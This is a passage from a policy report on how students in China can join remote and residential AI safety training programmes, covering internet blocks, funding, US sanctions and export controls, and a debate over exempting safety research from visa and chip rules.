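| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, for comparison | Full-time research with a mentor | 440 hours at 40 hours a week |

BlueDot Impact offers free group courses and has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022. Graduates of its technical course can apply for a 30-hour project with weekly advice from a safety expert. The organisation runs groups across time zones, so a student in Beijing should be able to join discussions at a reasonable hour.

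A group in China can also run the course on its own. BlueDot Impact lets anyone use and adapt its materials if they credit it and market the course under another name. A student society in Wuhan could discuss the readings in Chinese and replace links that do not open, although translating other people's articles may require their permission. Its members would not get BlueDot's certificate, career support or access to its Slack community. But BlueDot asks organisers to tell it about outstanding participants, which could help a student who has no contacts in the field.

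SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, with mentors from Google DeepMind, RAND, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. Participants work five to 20 hours a week and need no previous research experience. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* states no nationality rule and reports that most projects lead to a paper. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 participants in autumn 2025. Competition for places can be strong, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* mentions one project that received 249 applications.

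AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it invited proposals for 2026. Its organisers said any grant they received in time would go only to participants in low-income countries. China might not qualify, since the World Bank classes it as an upper-middle-income country. For its next edition, the camp budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute.

The camp also welcomes projects to stop or slow AI development, including organising technology workers. These are riskier for someone in China than the camp's research projects, because the authorities there do not tolerate independent labour organising.

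### Taking part from China

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether all of these programmes' tools work from mainland China. Stanford University does teach students there over Zoom, according to SPICE's *Stanford e-China Frequently Asked Questions*. In autumn 2026 it offered SPICE's course *AI and the Future of Being Human* for up to $4,000. A safety programme run by a small team may be less prepared for connection problems than a university that designs courses for China.

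Shared documents and videos are more likely to fail. TechCrunch's *Tencent helps Chinese students skip prohibitively low speeds for school websites overseas* (2021) reported that China blocked Google and YouTube and that many foreign academic sites loaded slowly. A course that keeps its worksheets in Google Docs would therefore exclude anyone who cannot get around the block.

China also blocks websites that researchers use every day. Rest of World (2024) showed, using data from GFWeb, a service that tests millions of websites, that the authorities had blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, months before the company reported problems. In the month the authorities first blocked ChatGPT, they blocked dozens of alternative chatbots and sites built on its technology. Researchers can download many of the models on Hugging Face from Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope,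 but a mentor may have to change a project's instructions to use them.

Some universities and companies use approved international connections. Other people often use virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around China's internet blocks, but Chinese rules forbid unapproved VPNs, and police have occasionally fined individuals for using them. A programme can reduce this risk by sending files directly and choosing tools that work without a VPN.

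Students can take BlueDot's courses and join AI Safety Camp for free, so payment is less of an obstacle at the start. Payment becomes harder when a project needs a subscription to a closed US model. Even a student with a foreign bank card would be breaking the developer's terms by using the model from Beijing. Sending money into China can also be difficult, because the country restricts how foreign non-profits fund activities there.

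### Mentoring at a distance

A remote mentor can suggest a project, correct an experiment and write a reference. For a student whose professor is unknown abroad, the reference may matter as much as the training. A reference is more credible after three months of joint work than after a few discussion sessions, so SPAR can help more with references than a reading course can.

Much of what people learn in a safety laboratory, such as which result a colleague distrusts or which team is about to hire, comes up in conversation outside scheduled meetings. Online programmes try to replace these conversations with chat groups, virtual coffee meetings and presentations. These help, but a participant who works five hours a week and sleeps while the mentor is at work will miss many such conversations.

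Mentors also cannot pass on their employers' access. SPAR notes that some mentors take part in a personal capacity, so one from Google DeepMind may not be allowed to run a student's experiment on an internal model. Anthropic's own fellowship is a much more direct route into a company, since more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship.

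Remote training sometimes leads to work. SPAR reports full-time job offers for participants. AI Safety Camp's former participants had found 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. That is about four jobs per camp over ten editions, and some of those people might have found work without it. These figures don't count participants in China separately, and those participants would still need a visa to take most jobs abroad.

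### Funding across borders

A scholarship that a student can use in several countries is still useful if one country refuses a visa. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, offered roughly this with its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. It paid tuition for five years and an annual stipend of $40,000 at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and offered $10,000 for research expenses. It also refunded shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five doctoral programmes.

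The institute names five fellows, of whom one is at an American university, three are in Britain and one is in Denmark. It does not give their nationalities, so the list does not show how many are Chinese citizens. The fellows' research had to concern ways to reduce risk in US-China relations on AI, which excluded most technical projects.

The Future of Life Institute took no fellowship applications in autumn 2026, saying it wanted to reassess the programme's direction. According to its *Fellowships*, the pause includes technical fellowships, and the institute has no date for reopening them. Since the pause covers every subject, there is little reason to attribute it to US-China tensions.

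The Cooperative AI Foundation still funds doctoral students. According to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, only its highest-ranked applicants receive payments for living costs, which are up to $40,000 a year for up to three years.

Much of the money for training outside the US still comes from American donors. Manifund puts AI safety donations by Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, at $409 million in 2025, and expects about $1 billion in 2026. AI Safety South Africa, which ran the Cape Town fellowship, had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for its general work. If US funders became unable or unwilling to support Chinese fellows, programmes on other continents could lose funding too.

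### US law outside the United States

US sanctions can limit who may join an online programme. Neuromatch, which runs remote research training, could not accept people based in Cuba, Syria or Crimea and was waiting for permission to enrol people in Iran, but it did not list China among the restricted places. A US funder or mentor may generally work with a Chinese student unless the student or their institution is on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list.

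Export controls also apply abroad, so a mentor may need a licence to show unpublished, controlled US technology to a Chinese citizen in Singapore. US citizens need a licence for some work abroad, such as supporting the production of advanced chips in China, but ordinary mentoring on interpretability is very different from such work.

Under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, a Chinese fellow who uses SASH's account should not count as a Chinese customer, but Fudan probably would if it rented the chips for the same project. The June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 covered foreign nationals everywhere, so it would still have applied to a Chinese researcher who moved from Shanghai to Singapore or Cape Town.

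### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Cost | Capacity | Main legal difficulty for someone in China | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fellowship | Stipend, housing and travel paid | Not published | A pass for a stay of 11 weeks | Research in Singapore or China, but no results yet |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | About $20,500 per fellow, paid by donors | 10 fellows in 2026 | South African visa | Another research programme or a doctorate |
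| PIBBSS in Cape Town | Stipend, housing and flight paid | About 20 fellows | South African visa | Research jobs, often in the US or Britain |
| BlueDot Impact | Free | Over 5,000 people since 2022 | Blocked websites | A longer programme |
| SPAR | No stipend advertised | 309 participants in autumn 2025 | Blocked websites and US companies' terms | A full-time fellowship, sometimes a job |
| AI Safety Camp | Free, but no stipend in 2026 | 27 projects in 2026 | Blocked websites and US companies' terms | More project work, sometimes a job |

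Starting online makes sense for a student in China. A BlueDot course takes a few evenings and lets them find out whether the subject suits them, and a SPAR project can lead to a paper and a reference. Both would strengthen an application to a programme in Singapore or to ERA in Cambridge, which sponsors visas. An engineer who already has research experience could apply to a residential programme straight away.

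The small number of residential places limits access more than their cost to students does. The two Cape Town programmes have about 30 places in total, open to applicants worldwide. SPAR can take ten times as many people in a single round, but its participants must then compete for the same small number of full-time places.

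## Should safety research be exempt from the restrictions?

US export and visa rules make no exception for AI safety research. Supporters of an exemption argue that both countries would be safer if their researchers could work together on the dangers of AI. Opponents reply that nobody can cleanly separate safety research from the technology the rules protect.

### The security case

The US government treats its lead in AI as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the US in AI talks with China, said the country's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right,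 helping Chinese developers catch up makes Americans less safe, even when the help comes from safety researchers.

Safety methods can also make a model a much better product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. The training also made the small model safer.

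Another worry is that researchers could pass what they learn to the Chinese state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work and makes no exception for those living abroad. A researcher in Berkeley with parents in Shanghai might find an official request for help hard to refuse.

Safety staff also see things that outsiders don't, such as unreleased models and the ways safeguards fail. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Someone who stole a safety team's records could learn how to break the safeguards of a model that millions of people use.

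Critics of academic exchange think open research can be harmful. In 2025 the US House select committee on China published *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report on Pentagon-supported research. It identified about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners over two years, more than half of them involving institutions linked to China's defence sector.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption point out that AI risks cross borders. A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen could cause deaths in both countries, wherever its developer is based. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects expert comments on the May 2026 summit. In it, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Anthropic's Mythos model made Beijing worry about its exposed telecom networks and infrastructure. Her colleague Paul Triolo suggests that Washington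 consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation in the early 1960s. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

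The second argument is that keeping a Chinese student out of a fellowship protects very little, because most safety research is eventually published and the student can read the paper a few months later.

The third is that the United States gains from the people it admits. Most Chinese researchers who earn US doctorates stay, and even those who leave have usually spent years working in American laboratories. The Quincy Institute argues that contact also shows Americans what Chinese scientists are working on, and that cutting it off increases the chance of "technological surprise". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials said government talks on AI safety also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

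### How well the arguments hold up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is good evidence that safety work can improve capabilities, but it does little to support restricting people by nationality. Its inventors published the method, and Chinese companies adopted it without needing to send anyone to the United States. A government that wanted to keep a similar method from China would have to stop researchers from publishing it, which would also keep it from most Americans.

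The law on intelligence work shows what Beijing can demand, but not how often it makes such demands or gets what it wants. The best-known American attempt to find such cases was the Justice Department's China Initiative. MIT Technology Review, cited by the Quincy Institute, counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property, and by 2021 about a third of all the cases had led to convictions. These figures suggest that prosecutors pursued too many people. They don't show how much spying went undetected, and the Quincy Institute accepts that theft and illicit technology transfer are real problems.

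Ding's case supports strict controls on what an AI company's staff can copy, but it has little bearing on a research fellow who studies open-weight models such as Llama or Qwen.

The argument about researchers who stay is weaker than it looks, at least for short programmes, because the high stay rates describe people with US doctorates, many of them already established. Someone who comes from Beijing on a J-1 visa for 12 weeks will normally go home. For such visitors, supporters of an exemption need to argue instead that Americans benefit when a Chinese AI company employs people who know how to test a model for deception. That argument depends on risks crossing borders and on the company listening to its safety staff.

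The evidence that risks cross borders is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Hackers anywhere can download an open-weight Chinese model, and Bessent conceded in his remark about cyberattacks that such a model's safeguards matter to Americans. A loss of control that starts in one country and does serious damage in another is still a prediction, although many American and Chinese researchers take it seriously.

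Much safety research becomes public, which reduces the need for an exemption from export law, because the exclusion for fundamental research already covers most work that people intend to publish. An exemption would make the most difference to visa decisions, where publishing gives no such protection, and to unpublished work, where the security objections are strongest.

### Which safety work reveals the most

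The term "safety research" covers projects with very different risks. Bucknall and colleagues name four things a government may fear when its researchers cooperate with a rival's:

- the work makes AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways
- the rival gains more than its partner does
- the work exposes secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid
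- the rival uses the access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They then consider how these fears apply to four areas of work. They judge that cooperation is easier on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against trying to cooperate on those too.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Verification adds little to anyone's capabilities because the developer already knows the answer. But an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner helping to develop verification tools could build in a flaw that later lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

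A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for when a developer should stop. Researchers need to reveal very little to write one, because it mostly consists of what both sides already know. The difficulty is more political, since governments and companies often use standards bodies to promote their own interests.

Evaluations vary most in how risky they are to share. A test for false or biased answers reveals almost nothing sensitive, and Chinese and American researchers can each contribute knowledge of their own language. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share because evaluators try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their methods can also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a prompting trick that greatly improved results on many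 tasks and later became part of how some reasoning models work. A developer who wants a model that can hack could also use the score on a good hacking test as a target.

The table extends their reasoning to the kinds of project a Chinese fellow might join. The ratings for interpretability and internal models are inferences from the four fears.

| Kind of work | What a partner could learn | Sensitivity |
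|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and safety standards | Mostly what both sides already know | Low |
| Interpretability on open-weight models | Methods that the team will publish | Low |
| Tests for false or biased answers | The test questions | Low |
| Verifying how much compute a developer used | Details of chips and data-centre security | Low to medium |
| Shared computing clusters | Little directly, but the chips have many uses | Medium |
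| Tests for cyber or weapons abilities | Ways to draw out dangerous skills | High |
| Safety work on a company's internal models | Unreleased abilities and flaws in safeguards | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Everyone who wrote the paper works at a Western institution, and a Chinese team might rank the risks differently. Events since its publication in April 2025 mostly support the high rating for cyber tests. The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a report about finding software vulnerabilities, and China's draft export controls cover AI that finds such vulnerabilities.

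American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on plenty of the research in the low-sensitivity rows. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and remained so through 2022, when their data end. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

A general exemption for "safety research" would cover the last row of the table as well as the first. A project-by-project exemption would be easier to defend. It would depend on which model the researcher will use, what the team will publish, and whether anyone needs access to a company's systems. The Quincy Institute recommends this approach for research in general. Under this approach, officials could consider nationality as one factor but could not refuse someone on that basis alone.

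### A visa exception for named programmes

The State Department could exempt fellows of approved safety programmes from Proclamation 10043 without a new law by using the proclamation's national-interest exemption. In April 2021, the department used such a clause to exempt students as a group from the pandemic travel bans on several countries, including China.

Only Congress could remove the legal presumption that a J-1 applicant wants to immigrate. Security checks would also continue unless the department changed its procedures, so the exception would have to include a faster check to help a short programme much.

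The main objection is that a spy would know from the exception which programme to apply to. Consular officers are also poorly placed to judge whether a project on a model's inner workings is really about safety. Supporters can reply that each fellow would still go through a security check, and that the department could limit the exception to projects that use public models and will lead to published papers. This reply answers the objection fairly well for a graduate of Beihang University who wants to study Qwen in Berkeley, but not for a fellow whose mentor wants to use an unreleased model at Anthropic.

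The scheme would be small, so officials could examine each Chinese fellow's project. They could also publish the number of refusals, which would provide some of the missing data.

### Clearer guidance on published research

BIS could explain how its existing exclusions apply to AI safety. It can issue answers to common questions at any time, and Congress has exempted export-control rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so even a formal change could be quick. Guidance would be most useful on questions such as these:

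- Does a project still count as fundamental research if the team publishes the results but withholds one dangerous detail?
- May an evaluator send secret test questions to a Chinese developer on the Entity List?
- When does a model's answer in a weapons test become controlled technology?
- What records should a safety programme keep if it isn't a university?

Clear answers could help someone evade the controls, for example by falsely claiming that a secret project was meant for publication. But BIS already makes the exclusion depend on the intention to publish, and it could ask for a written publication plan as evidence. Unclear rules can also lead to excessive restrictions. The NeurIPS organisers barred far more institutions than the law required, even though they had lawyers to advise them.

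Guidance alone may not be enough for universities. The Quincy Institute says that universities that can't afford export-control experts tend to "over-correct" and restrict legitimate projects, so it wants federal funding for such experts. A small safety programme has even fewer people to read the rules. Better guidance would make colleagues less afraid to work with Chinese researchers, but it would not get those researchers visas.

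### Supervised compute for safety projects

A government or non-profit organisation could run a computing cluster for approved safety projects and let Chinese institutions use it under supervision. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international research cluster of this kind, similar to the particle physics laboratory CERN. Researchers could also use it to test ways of verifying what people use chips for.

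The legal requirements depend on a cluster's size and location. A cluster in the United States would probably need no export licence. One in Singapore might stay below the 12 million limit on combined processing performance in the November 2026 remote-access rule. For example, 500 H100s total about 7.9 million. For clusters above that limit, BIS could grant a licence or extend the exemption it now gives recommender systems to safety research.

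Opponents correctly point out that the chips used to train a lie detector can also train a weapon, but a cluster's size limits what it can do. At 40% of peak speed, 500 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a day. They would take roughly four days to train the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders and about 16 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework. Such a cluster would give safety researchers much more computing power than a university group normally has, but it would not be a practical way to train a frontier model from scratch.

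Fine-tuning an existing model for hacking would take far less compute, so the operator would still have to check what users ran. Bucknall and colleagues note that a shared system makes a rival's progress easier to detect. The operator's checks could put off Chinese users, because American staff would see their unpublished code. The cluster would help most with experiments that involve training.

Large international projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues mention that ITER, the fusion reactor that rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule. Renting existing chips would avoid most of that delay.

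### Joint testing by government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could test models with Chinese institutes. The two governments could arrange this by executive agreement, without a treaty. American staff would still have to follow export law when they shared unpublished test material, and some possible partners, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are on the Entity List. Congress could also forbid spending on joint testing. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China without special clearance.

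Joint tests may require each side to give the other privileged access to its models and testing systems, which Bucknall and colleagues consider a serious risk. The institutes could avoid this by agreeing on a public set of tests, running them separately and comparing the results. Each would test its own country's closed models, and both could test the same open-weight model to see whether their methods agree. Some of the software needed is already in use, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory runs the British institute's Inspect.

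If each side tested separately, neither could be sure that the other reported its results honestly. The open-weight comparison would help, and verification methods could eventually help more. Starting with tests for false answers or failures in different languages would also let the institutes get used to working together before they discussed weapons. A few government scientists would benefit directly, but students would benefit only if the institutes published the tests or took on visiting researchers.

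### What the 2026 US-China dialogue covers

The US and Chinese governments held an official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks. A meeting planned for September was to be the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

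On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Later that week, during Xi's state visit, the governments agreed to create the incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical on these points except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions researchers, visas or joint projects.

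In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This comes closest to safety research, and Bucknall and colleagues see room for agreement in this area, provided the two sides exchange procedures and not ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. But Bessent was stating an expectation, and officials can exchange documents without letting any researcher travel. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

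Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also defended the new limits on remote access to chips, which took effect on the day of the meeting.

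Public accounts of these meetings mention no agreement to exchange researchers and no exemption for safety work from the chip or visa rules. The two presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects tariffs and the trade truce to be on the agenda.
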